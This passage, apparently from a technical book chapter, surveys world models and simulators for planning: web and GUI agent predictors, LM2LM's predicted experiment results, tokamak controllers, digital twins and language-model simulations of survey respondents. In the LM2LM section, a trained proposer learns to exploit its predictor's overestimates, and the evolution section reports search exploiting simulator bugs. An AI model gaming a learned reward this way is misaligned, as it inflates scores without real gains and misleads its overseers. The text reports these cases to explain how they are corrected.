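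WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead. With two or three steps it still beat the reactive agent, but by less, because errors accumulate, as in other rollouts, and because GPT-4o tended to imagine helpful next actions that the predicted page did not offer. If a planner can always imagine a button that leads straight to the right product, every first click seems to lead to success, so the scores no longer separate good clicks from bad ones.

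Even one-step predictions can be wrong. In a separate test on 44 tasks, the researchers checked whether the right action scored at least as high as several wrong ones. With GPT-4o as the predictor, it did so in 81% of situations, but it did so at every step in only 52% of tasks. The tasks had 3.2 such situations on average, and 0.81 to the power of 3.2 is 0.51, so one-step errors are enough to explain the lower figure. The test counted ties as correct, which makes the predictor look better than it is.

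Running GPT-4o for every candidate click takes a lot of compute, so Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller predictor, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million examples. To create them, a program clicked, hovered and typed more or less at random on live websites, and another model described how each action changed the screenshot. Dreamer-7B came close to GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, with success rates of 21.9%, 35.0% and 24.0%.

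### A predictor trained on what changes

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, first tested whether language models can predict what a click does. They gave four models a page and the correct action, and asked which of two similar pages would come next. The models were right about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Accurate predictions would have helped, since GPT-4o chose the correct action from ten options 53% of the time when given only the current page, and 73% of the time when also given the real next pages.

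Chae and colleagues therefore trained a predictor, starting from Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so a model trained to write out the whole next page mostly learns to copy. They instead used a matching algorithm to list the elements that a click had added, deleted or updated, and had a language model turn the list into a short description. They trained the predictor to write these descriptions, using about 14,000 recorded steps.

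On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of websites, using the predictor to choose among GPT-4o's proposed actions raised success from 12.8% to 16.6%. Tree search on the site itself raised a somewhat stronger agent from 15.0% to 19.2%, nearly the same gain, but took 748 seconds per task instead of 140 and cost 6.8 times as much in language model fees. The fees were higher partly because the tree-search agent also processed images.

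A smaller test on 200 tasks shows how much the training contributed.

| How the planner scored actions | Success |
|---|---|
| Without predictions | 18.0% |
| With predictions from GPT-4o-mini, untrained | 17.5% |
| With a predictor trained to write the whole page | 14.5% |
| With a predictor trained to describe changes | 22.0% |

Without extra training, GPT-4o-mini did not help as a predictor here, whereas GPT-4o did help WebDreamer. The two results are compatible because GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model and the benchmarks differ. Both early systems failed on most tasks, and they are useful mainly for the comparisons they provide between methods.

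Chae and colleagues also sorted 50 wrong predictions by type. In 42% of them, the predictor made up something that would not be on the page, such as products the store doesn't sell. Another 26% were wrong about how part of a page works, such as predicting that a search would succeed when the agent had left the old text in the search box. Another 24% were correct but too vague to be useful.

### Information that is not on the screen

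The made-up products show a limit that better training can't fully remove. A store's search results come from its database, and a predictor that receives only the current page has to guess them. The same page can also lead to different results because of:

- account data, such as an expired card or a voucher the user has already spent;
- the state of the server, such as whether another customer has just bought the last item;
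- other people, who may edit the same document or answer a message in ways that are hard to predict;
- recent changes to the site. Dreamer-7B knows nothing of a checkout page that a shop redesigned after the researchers collected their data.

When a page doesn't show what an action will do, the best possible prediction is a probability. Suppose a user wants to swap a flight for a cheaper one. Cancelling saves $50 if the ticket is refundable and loses $300 if it isn't, and the page looks the same either way. If 80% of such tickets are refundable, cancelling is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300 = −$20 on average. Opening the fare conditions first, and cancelling only if they allow a refund, is worth 0.8 × 50 = $40.

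WebDreamer's scoring scale would get this wrong even if its predictions matched the true odds. Cancelling would complete the task in 80% of the predictions and fail in 20%, for a score of 0.8. Opening the fare conditions would be "on the right track", for a score of 0.5. The planner would cancel because the scale gives the same score, 0, to a harmless wrong click and to the loss of $300. A planner for real accounts needs a score that counts damage and values actions that only gather information. A simulator that developers use only to block harmful actions has the same problem.

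### Predicted screenshots of office software

Office programs have less hidden state, because most of what matters is in the open document. They are also largely deterministic, but an agent can't freely try out actions, since undo is limited and one mistake can spoil a long piece of work.

In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a system that predicts the next screen in Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint in two stages. First, a vision-language model receives the current screenshot and a proposed action and describes what will change, such as a dialog box opening. Then an image-editing model changes the screenshot to match the description, leaving the rest as it was.

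The training data came from recordings of agents using Office. GPT-5 compared the screenshots before and after each action and wrote a reference description. The first model learned to reproduce these descriptions. Further training then rewarded accuracy and penalized descriptions of the wrong length.

The predictions were useful but often wrong. GPT-5 also acted as the judge and gave the descriptions an average score of 0.69 out of 1, up from 0.60 before training. The predicted screenshots scored 0.72 for readable and correct text, compared with 0.31 when the image editor worked directly from the action. As agents, GPT-4.1-mini chose the same next action from the predicted description as from the real screenshot 56% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 47% of the time.

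Guan and colleagues measured the benefit by letting the acting models preview their candidate actions, without changing the models themselves. In one task, adding a password to an Excel workbook, the predicted screens led the agent to click "Protect Workbook" instead of an irrelevant button. The table shows the average task scores.

| Acting model | No predictor | Predicted screenshot | Screenshot and description |
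|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.390 | 0.419 | 0.414 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.409 |
| GPT-4o | 0.456 | 0.472 | 0.462 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.392 | 0.407 | 0.365 |

The screenshots helped all four models slightly. The researchers highlight gains of 8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 4% for GPT-4o, but these are relative and correspond to 2.9 and 1.6 percentage points. When the written description was added, every model performed worse than with the screenshot alone, and two performed worse than with no predictor. The researchers suggest that the two predictions sometimes contradicted each other, or that their errors added up.

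### Newer models on phone apps

In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test on Android apps with stronger acting models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They compared their own method, which works in latent space, with two existing predictors, one that writes code for the next screen and one that generates the screen as an image. The table shows success rates on AndroidWorld, where agents carry out whole tasks in real apps.

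| Acting model | No predictor | Screen as code | Screen as image | Latent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 54.5% | 56.3% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.7% | 28.6% | 33.9% | 40.2% |

Predicted screens made almost no difference to the two strongest models or did harm. With the code predictor, GPT-5.6 completed two more tasks out of 112, but each task took 2.9 times as long. Generating images made it about 18 times slower. In a separate test on single steps from recorded phone sessions, both predictors lowered the success rate of every acting model. Yu and colleagues found that the predicted screen often stayed close to the current one even when the real screen changed a great deal, so the agent learned little about what its action would do.

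The latent method did better and added only 11% to GPT-5.6's running time. Most of its benefit came from training a model to score candidate actions, which raised success with Qwen3-VL-8B from 27.7% to 36.4% without any prediction. Training that model to also predict a representation of the next screen added 3.8 percentage points. The researchers then removed the prediction part, so the finished system scores actions without simulating them. Learning to predict *Minecraft* video helped Dreamer 4's policy in a similar way.

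### Agents that had an exact simulator

An exact copy of the environment would make no prediction errors and would include everything that a screenshot leaves out. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether agents can make use of one. They chose four control tasks:

- FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into a hole;
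- Sokoban, in which it pushes boxes onto targets and can get them stuck for good;
- Navigation, in which it moves to a target through a realistic three-dimensional scene;
- PrimitiveSkill, in which it directs a simulated robot arm to move objects.

At each step, the agent could either take an action for real or try it in a copy of the current situation and see the result. The researchers compared this agent with the same agent without a copy. The last column shows the share of attempts in which an agent used the copy at least once.

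| Model | Success without the copy | Success with the copy | Used the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

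Six of the nine models did worse with the copy, one did the same and two improved slightly. GPT-5's average understates its gains on the two grid games, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban. Its success rate fell slightly on Navigation.

The models' rare use of the copy was only part of the problem. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every attempt, and its success fell the most. When Qian and colleagues required all the models to simulate before acting, average success fell on every task, and by more than when simulation was optional. Attempts with many simulations also tended to fail, although this may be because models simulate more in difficult situations.

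The researchers used GPT-4o to help classify what went wrong. Simulation helped when it improved the agent's plan or its understanding of the situation. More often, the agent kept replanning without making progress, repeated the same actions, misread the result or lost track of the task. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several options.

Because the copy was exact, wrong predictions can't explain why agents in Qian and colleagues' study didn't gain from it. The study therefore tests how well an agent decides what to simulate, interprets the result and acts on it. WebDreamer gives much of this work to an ordinary program, which simulates every remaining candidate and picks the one with the highest score. This may be why agents gained from WebDreamer's predictions even though they were imperfect. The tasks also differed, so a proper comparison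 would have to run both methods on the same tasks. But a simple search program could cross the frozen lake by trying routes in the same copy until one reached the other side.

Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Access to the generator changed average accuracy by no more than one percentage point, and GPT-5 never used it. A stronger video generator made almost no difference to GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini.

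Training may help models use a simulator. After learning from 531 successful interactions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 45% to 48% on FrozenLake, but it did not improve on a set of picture questions unlike its training data. Models newer than GPT-5, the newest in the study, may also use a simulator better. Yu and colleagues' results with GPT-5.6 don't show whether they do, because the predicted phone screens contained errors.

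### Predicting the results of machine-learning experiments

Some software actions are reversible but slow and expensive. Researchers normally have to retrain a language model to find out whether a change to its training recipe helps. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LM2LM, a system that avoids most of these runs by predicting their results. It trains one language model, the proposer, to suggest better recipes. A second language model predicts how well each suggestion would work, and this prediction serves as the proposer's reward.

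The predictor estimates the gain, b − ℓ, where b is the model's error on test text with the standard recipe and ℓ is its error with the proposed one. A positive gain means the change helped. The predictor's weights stay fixed, and it bases its predictions on a list of real experiments and their results, which it receives with each proposal.

Predicting the results of proposals instead of testing them saves a lot of computing time and money. Training a fairly small model can take 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 processor. Training the proposer typically involves 100 rounds of 32 situations, with eight proposals per situation, or 25,600 proposals in total. Testing every proposal with a 45-hour training run would take 1.15 million processor-hours and cost over $16 million.

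As the proposer learns, however, it starts to favour proposals that the predictor overrates. Lin and colleagues therefore pause training at intervals, carry out some of the new proposals that the predictor rates most highly, and add the real results to the predictor's list. Most of these runs check predictions that the proposer is learning to exploit. The predictor's rankings of new proposals eventually became worse than random without this correction, but largely kept their accuracy with it.

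The researchers then judged the proposers by real training runs on tasks they had held back. The table shows the results for ordinary language models, which write one word or word piece at a time. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

| Proposer | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained to copy 300 past proposals | −12.2 | 72% |
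| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 past results to read | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 past results to read | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained by LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% |

LM2LM had the highest average gain, and its data cost a third less to produce than the 300 experiments. But it beat GPT-6-sol in only 31 of 60 direct comparisons, and more of its proposals made results worse. Its higher average must therefore come from the size of its wins and losses, not from winning more often. It won 13 of 18 comparisons on diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling it in.

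The real runs mainly correct overestimates, because a good recipe that the predictor underrates seldom gets tested, as with the lift in the delivery robot example. LM2LM gives the proposer a small bonus for less common kinds of change, which keeps some variety in its suggestions, but the predictor still determines which ones get a real test.

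## Physics simulators and digital twins of machines

Engineers know the equations that govern many machines, so they can write a simulator by hand instead of training one on recordings. Such a simulator can predict the results of actions that nobody has tried, as long as its equations still hold. It can also be wrong, because programs contain bugs, machines wear out and equations leave things out.

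### What makes a simulator a digital twin

A simulator of wind turbines in general is not a digital twin. A digital twin simulates one particular turbine and changes as that turbine changes. The US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) gives a definition with four parts:

- A digital twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system.
- Data from the real system keep updating it.
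- It can make predictions that go beyond the available data.
- It informs decisions that create value.

The definition covers patients and cities as well as machines, though simulating people raises problems of its own.

A two-way link between the model and the real system is also central to the definition. Measurements correct the model, and the model's predictions change what people or control programs do to the machine. For example, if sensors on the turbine pick up a new vibration, the twin raises its estimate of the damage to a blade and predicts that the blade will last longer at a lower speed. The operator slows the turbine, and the sensors then show whether the vibration has changed as predicted. This loop can run in real time or much more slowly, as when engineers update the twin of an aircraft engine after each flight.

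### Three separate checks

The National Academies distinguish three checks. Verification determines whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation assesses how well the model represents the real world for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the predictions could be and identifies why.

Suppose a motor is at 80 °C when it shuts down in a room at 20 °C, and operators may restart it once it is below 45 °C. The model assumes that the motor's temperature T falls in proportion to its difference from the room's:

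dT/dt = −k(T − 20), with k = 0.1 per minute

The exact solution after ten minutes is 20 + 60e⁻¹ = 42.1 °C. A program that calculates the cooling in two steps of five minutes gets 35 °C, because it applies the cooling rate at the start of each step to the whole step. With ten steps of one minute, it gets 40.9 °C. Verification can find this error without a real motor.

Now suppose engineers know k only to within 20%. Uncertainty quantification works out how much this could change the prediction. Here, the temperature after ten minutes could be anywhere from 38 to 47 °C, so the operators can't be sure that a restart is safe.

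Finally, a thermometer on the real motor reads 52 °C, perhaps because another hot machine stands next to it. Validation reveals this error, which smaller steps would not have removed. The range of 38 to 47 °C did not account for the error because it was calculated on the assumption that the equation was right.

A digital twin needs these checks repeatedly, because a repair, a new sensor or a new kind of decision can make an earlier check out of date. The National Academies therefore expect some twins to need continual validation.

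### How search exploits hand-written physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, collects cases in which evolutionary algorithms found solutions their programmers did not expect. These algorithms repeatedly keep the highest-scoring candidates and vary them, so they search a simulator much as a planner does.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that could swim. His physics engine calculated movement in steps and made large errors when something moved very fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds. When Sims selected for jumping, creatures evolved to exploit a bug in the collision code, launching themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two body parts together in a certain way.

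Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The algorithm found solutions with forces so large that the computer could not store the number and recorded it as zero. These solutions got perfect scores, but in a real landing they would probably have killed the pilot.

Both programmers had written down the physics, but search still found places where their programs failed to follow it. These are failures of verification, and a programmer can fix such bugs. A learned world model has no equations to check its answers against, so developers have to compare them with real outcomes or with the results of a better simulator.

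### Domain randomisation and the robot hand

Even a simulator without bugs depends on values that engineers seldom know exactly, such as the friction between a finger and a block. In domain randomisation, developers train a policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different values. This makes it harder for the policy to rely on a trick that works in only one version. The higher temperature in the learned version of *Doom* had a similar effect.

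OpenAI used this method in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to requested orientations. The policy trained only in a simulation that varied the block's size and weight, the friction, the motors and the camera images. On the real hand, it completed a median of 13 rotations in a row before failing, compared with 0 for a policy trained without the variations.

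*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (OpenAI, 2019) widened the simulator's parameter ranges automatically as the policy improved. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the solution took 15 turns, and in 20% when it took 26, the most that any scramble requires. A conventional program chose which faces to turn, so these rates measure how well the hand moved the cube and kept hold of it.

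Domain randomisation can vary only the quantities that the simulator models. If a physics engine does not model glue, glued blocks will separate in simulation at any friction setting, and a policy can succeed in a million such simulations without learning anything about glue. Wider ranges also have a drawback, because the policy has to handle conditions that may never occur.

### Plasma control in the TCV tokamak

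A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, in place. TCV, a tokamak at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, has 19 control coils. Its control system sets their voltages 10,000 times per second.

Tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better, but they tend to drift up or down. In one TCV experiment, this instability had a growth rate of 1,400 per second. Without correction, a small displacement would grow by 15% between two decisions and fourfold within a millisecond. The controller therefore has no time to search through a simulator before each action.

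Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, therefore used their simulator only to train a policy. The simulator computes:

- the currents in the coils and the vessel, from the voltages;
- the plasma's position and shape, from the balance between magnetic forces and pressure;
- the total current in the plasma, which it treats as an electrical circuit;
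- the readings that TCV's magnetic sensors would give.

It uses simple curves with two adjustable numbers, one for the plasma's pressure and one for how strongly the current concentrates in the centre, instead of computing how heat and current spread inside the plasma.

The researchers trained the policy with an actor-critic algorithm, as in Dreamer, but the experience came from a hand-written physics simulator. Five thousand copies of the simulator ran in parallel, usually for one to three days. Each run used different values for the plasma's electrical resistance and for the two adjustable numbers, within ranges taken from earlier experiments. The policy didn't receive these values, so it had to learn to work with all of them. The researchers also added delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets based on measurements of the real equipment.

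The researchers knew that the simulator was inaccurate in some conditions, and used "learned-region avoidance" to keep the policy away from them. If the plasma entered such a region or exceeded an operating limit, the simulation stopped and the policy received a large negative reward. For example, TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero output when a coil's current changes direction and the controller requests too little voltage. The researchers designed the reward to discourage currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current. MOPO also penalizes actions where its model may be wrong, but it estimates the uncertainty automatically, whereas the TCV researchers had to know about a problem before they could account for it.

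The trained policy then ran on the real machine without further adjustment. In the first test, it changed the plasma's current, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 cm vertically and returned it to its starting condition. The typical error in the plasma's shape was 0.75 cm, against a goal of 2 cm, and the error in its current was 0.62 kiloamperes, against a goal of 5. The shape measurements are accurate only to about 1 cm. In other experiments, the same method produced several more complex shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

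These results show that a simulator can leave out much of the physics and still be used to train a useful controller. But a conventional controller still started each plasma, and the policy wasn't guaranteed to prevent disruptions, which are sudden losses of plasma control that can damage the machine. Degrave and colleagues advise a separate protection system for any tokamak that can't tolerate certain disruptions.

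### Later results on tokamaks

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) addresses another threat to the plasma, an instability that breaks up the magnetic field confining it.

*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator for the end of a plasma pulse, when operators reduce the current. Existing simulators handle this phase poorly because many quantities change at once. The researchers combined physics equations with neural networks and trained the simulator on 311 past pulses, only five of which came close to the high-performance conditions they wanted to test. It could simulate about 10,000 shutdowns per second, and the researchers used it with reinforcement learning to plan the current, the plasma's shape and the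 heating in advance.

One test pulse ended in a disruption because small errors in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the plasma much less stable. The researchers added random gap errors to the training. Later pulses had similar errors, but the instability did not grow in the same way.

Before the last day of tests, Wang and colleagues retrained the simulator and recorded its predictions. All four pulses ended successfully. Two started from 170 kiloamperes, about 20% above the earlier tests and a level at which TCV had no shutdown data. The experiment had only nine pulses, two of which were used to fix a software problem, so the researchers urge caution about its statistics. Their procedure resembles the loop of a digital twin, since they used measurements to correct the simulator between test days and then sent its plans back to the machine.

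A plasma shape controller that performed well in simulation did less well on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) tested the controller in the simulator used to train it, in an independent simulator and on the real machine. The table shows its errors for one pulse. The x-point is a point where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself.

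| Measure | Training simulator | Second simulator | DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the boundary | 4.02 cm | 4.50 cm | 3.41 cm |
| Error of the x-point | 1.03 cm | 2.76 cm | 6.91 cm |

The boundary was slightly more accurate on the real machine than in simulation, but the x-point was much less accurate. One possible explanation is a constant offset in DIII-D's magnetic sensors. The usual software corrects for it, but the learned controller used the raw readings. If so, checking one simulator against the other could not have revealed the offset, because neither included it.

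The same study shows that too much domain randomisation can harm a controller. On DIII-D, 33 of the 114 magnetic sensors that can fail (29%) were out of action. The researchers trained controllers with different shares of sensors switched off at random, then tested them in the simulator with the real set of failures. The average boundary error was 5.4 cm with 10% switched off in training, 4.1 cm with 30% and 3.9 cm with 50%, but at 50% the plasma lost its required form on some targets. A controller trained with exactly the right 33 sensors missing had an error of 3.4 cm, about 0.7 cm less than the 30% controller, which was also prepared for other failures.

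In the independent simulator, DIII-D's standard controller was more accurate than the learned one, with a boundary error of 1.87 cm on the same pulse. But the learned controller can cope with missing sensors without a separate backup.

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, tested a learned controller on the real machine in more than ten pulses. In seven representative pulses, it usually kept the average vertical error between 1 and 5 mm, about as well as the standard controller, while driving the coils less hard. The researchers had added a simple correction that grows while an error persists, to compensate for differences between the simulator and the machine.

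Simulators also help to plan pulses that nobody has run. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to build up a plasma in a simulation of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The controller reached the required magnetic shape in 86% of 1,024 target scenarios and kept it until the end in 58%. The final success rate was 73% to 74% for currents up to 300 kiloamperes, but 28% for higher currents.

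The researchers believe many of the failed targets are impossible without extra heating. But a target could also fail in the simulator because the controller is weak, and they assume the simulator is correct. Operators can use the results to choose what to try first on EAST, but the results don't show that EAST will behave as the simulator does.

### EMPIRIC: an agent that corrects its own simulator

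In all these cases, people noticed what the simulator lacked and changed it. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EMPIRIC*, gave this job to a language model, Claude Opus 5. The agent starts with a physics engine that can predict how solid objects move and collide, but not what glue, wind or a stove does. It then works as follows:

1. It tries actions and records what happens.
2. It writes program code for whatever the physics engine lacks.
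3. It estimates the unknown numbers in the program by replaying its recorded actions in the simulator and comparing the results.
4. It tests possible plans in the simulator and carries out the most promising one.
5. If the result contradicts the prediction, it stops and revises the plan or the program.

Suppose the agent glues two blocks together and lifts one. The blocks come apart on the first try but hold on the second, although they looked the same before both lifts. No value for friction or weight can explain the difference. The agent can add a hidden quantity that tracks how long the blocks have touched, and a rule that joins them once that time passes a threshold.

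The agent rarely knows such a threshold exactly, so it simulates each plan with 16 sets of values that fit its data. If a plan works with 14 of them, its estimated chance of success is 14/16, or 87.5%. The same method can show which experiments are worth doing. If the blocks hold in half the simulations and fail in the other half, the experiment provides up to one bit of information. If 15 of the 16 simulations have the same outcome, it provides at most about 0.34 bits on average.

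The researchers tested the agent on five simulated tasks:

- arranging dominoes so that the chain goes round a corner;
- gluing blocks into a bridge;
- releasing balloons so that a box floats at a given height;
- filling and boiling jugs of water without spilling;
- moving a ball to a target with fans.

Each run included at least one practice task and a harder test, and counted as a success only if the agent solved everything. All the agents in the table used the same language model and robot skills, with five runs per task.

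| Agent | Successful runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| No simulator supplied | 16 |
| Physics engine and scene supplied, no help with modelling | 14 |
| Writes its own simulator without the supplied engine | 16 |
| Exact physics supplied | 25 |
| EMPIRIC without its fitting tool | 20 |
| EMPIRIC without explicit uncertainty | 21 |

EMPIRIC did as well as an agent with the exact physics, and much better than the three agents that had less help with modelling. Many of their failures came from assuming that a new situation would work like an old one. Some agents treated a corner in a domino chain like a straight section, although a domino hit at an angle may turn instead of falling forward. In the fan task, some did not allow for the time the robot needs to switch on a fan, so the ball rolled off the platform.

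The last two rows show that uncertainty matters most when the agent can't undo a mistake. Both reduced versions solved every run of the boiling and fan tasks, sometimes in fewer steps than the full system. All their failures on the balloon task were balloons that burst on the ceiling, which the agent couldn't undo. In one run, the version without explicit uncertainty relied on a prediction that the balloons would clear the ceiling by 15 mm, although earlier flights had overshot their predictions by more than that. The full system compared such a margin with its past errors and rejected the plan.

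In the bridge task, EMPIRIC's own simulator predicted the wrong position for the finished beam as the robot lifted it. The agent still used the simulator to test where to put individual blocks, then measured the real beam's tilt before deciding where to let go.

The researchers also tried EMPIRIC once on a real robot, with a fan, a light domino and a heavy one. At first the agent did not know the strength of the wind or the weight of either domino. After two experiments, it concluded that the fan alone could not move the heavy domino far enough, so it placed the light domino upwind to fall against the heavy one. The simulator predicted that the heavy domino would slide 10.1 cm, give or take 2.3 cm, and it slid 9.9 cm.

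The plan is impressive because the agent had never seen one domino hit the other. But this was a single run, and the prediction depended partly on an assumed upper limit of 400 grams for the heavy domino's weight. The heavy domino had not moved in the experiment, so the data gave only a lower limit on its weight.

Liang and colleagues also did not test whether plans with an estimated success rate of 90% actually succeed nine times out of ten. The 16 simulations run the same program, so they can all be wrong in the same way, like an ensemble of models trained on the same data.

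### A measured machine and an unfamiliar kitchen

TCV is a favourable case for a simulator because its coils and vessel stay the same from one pulse to the next, and its operators know the most important equations. The policy received 34 measurements of magnetic flux, 38 of the local magnetic field and 19 of coil currents, 10,000 times a second. When a plan failed, researchers could compare detailed records with the prediction and try again with another pulse. Even so, they had to discover for themselves that small gap errors could cause a disruption.

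A household robot may be unable to sense a condition that determines whether its plan works. Suppose it is about to put a heavy pot on a shelf, and one of the brackets has a crack hidden behind the wood. A simulator that models the brackets as sound will predict success for any pot within the shelf's weight limit. Domain randomisation would help only if someone had thought to vary the brackets' strength. A system like EMPIRIC could add the crack to its program afterwards, but it might have no evidence of the crack until the pot fell.

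In EMPIRIC's experiments, the agent also received the shape of every object and a list of features to observe, so it didn't have to find the relevant things in a cluttered room. It could also restart its practice tasks after a failure. A robot in a real kitchen could imitate restarting by choosing actions that it can still reverse. It could rest part of the pot's weight on the shelf, check whether the shelf bends more than the simulator predicts, and lift the pot away if it does. This would detect a bracket that gives way slowly, but not one that snaps without bending first.

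## Simulated people

Unlike physical objects, people respond to what they hear and expect, so judging many ordinary actions requires predicting how people will react. A charity choosing the wording of an appeal needs to know who will donate. A shop setting a price needs to know who will still buy, and a council changing a parking rule needs to know where drivers will go instead.

Some researchers now use language models to make these predictions. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation for emergency planning at a university graduation. It fills a stadium with about 13,000 simulated people, of whom 2,928 are students and the rest are their family and friends. Some have limited mobility, which changes how they move through the crowd.

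### How a language model stands in for a person

The simplest method is to give the model a person's demographic profile, such as age, gender, race and politics, then tell it to answer a question as that person would. Researchers can also add an interview transcript or the person's answers to earlier surveys. They often call the result a digital twin, although few of these twins receive the steady stream of new measurements that keeps a machine's digital twin up to date.

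In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated the tests two weeks later.

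The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for the simulations. For each prediction, the researchers withheld the person's real answer, and they dropped questions that overlapped too much with the interview or with other survey questions. The table shows how often the predicted answer matched the real one on 150 survey questions.

| Source of the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
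| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, given both | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always repeat their own answers, so the last row serves as the benchmark. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a normalised accuracy of 92%, but predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores 75% on this scale. Measuring from that baseline is more informative, and the best prompted simulation covered about two-thirds of the distance from there to people's own consistency.

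A predictor can match people's answers more often than people match their own earlier answers. If someone answers a question at random, with an 80% chance of saying yes each time, they will agree with their earlier answer only 68% of the time, while a predictor that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time.

The interview was useful partly because it contained the answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Much of it was redundant, since removing 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

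In the economic games, the extra information did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with both sources and 0.27 with demographics alone, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The simulated players' choices were closer than real players' choices to those that would earn the most money. This is a bad sign for testing prices on simulated customers, because real customers also choose with money at stake.

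### The Columbia study

A group at Columbia University got much weaker results in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026). They compared 1,784 people with their digital twins across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a particular article. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 83%. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows how well the twins distinguish one person from another.

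| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

An earlier version of *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cited 81.7% as people's own consistency on other tasks. Normalised by that figure, the twins' score is 92%, the same as that of Park and colleagues' best prompted simulation. But GPT-4.1 with no information about the person scores 90%.

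The personal information improved the correlation more than the accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A simulation based on demographics might give 3 for both, while their twins give 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the twins' ratings show who feels less in control. A conventional machine-learning model would need the real answers of about 180 participants in the new study to match the twins' correlation.

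The twins' answers varied too little in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave without personal information than to those of the people the twins represented. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

Other errors went in a consistent direction. The twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the real participants and more likely to consider other people trustworthy. They also answered factual questions almost perfectly and gave more rational answers. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a well-known experiment but not in an unpublished one. GPT-4.1 had probably learned the well-known result from its training data.

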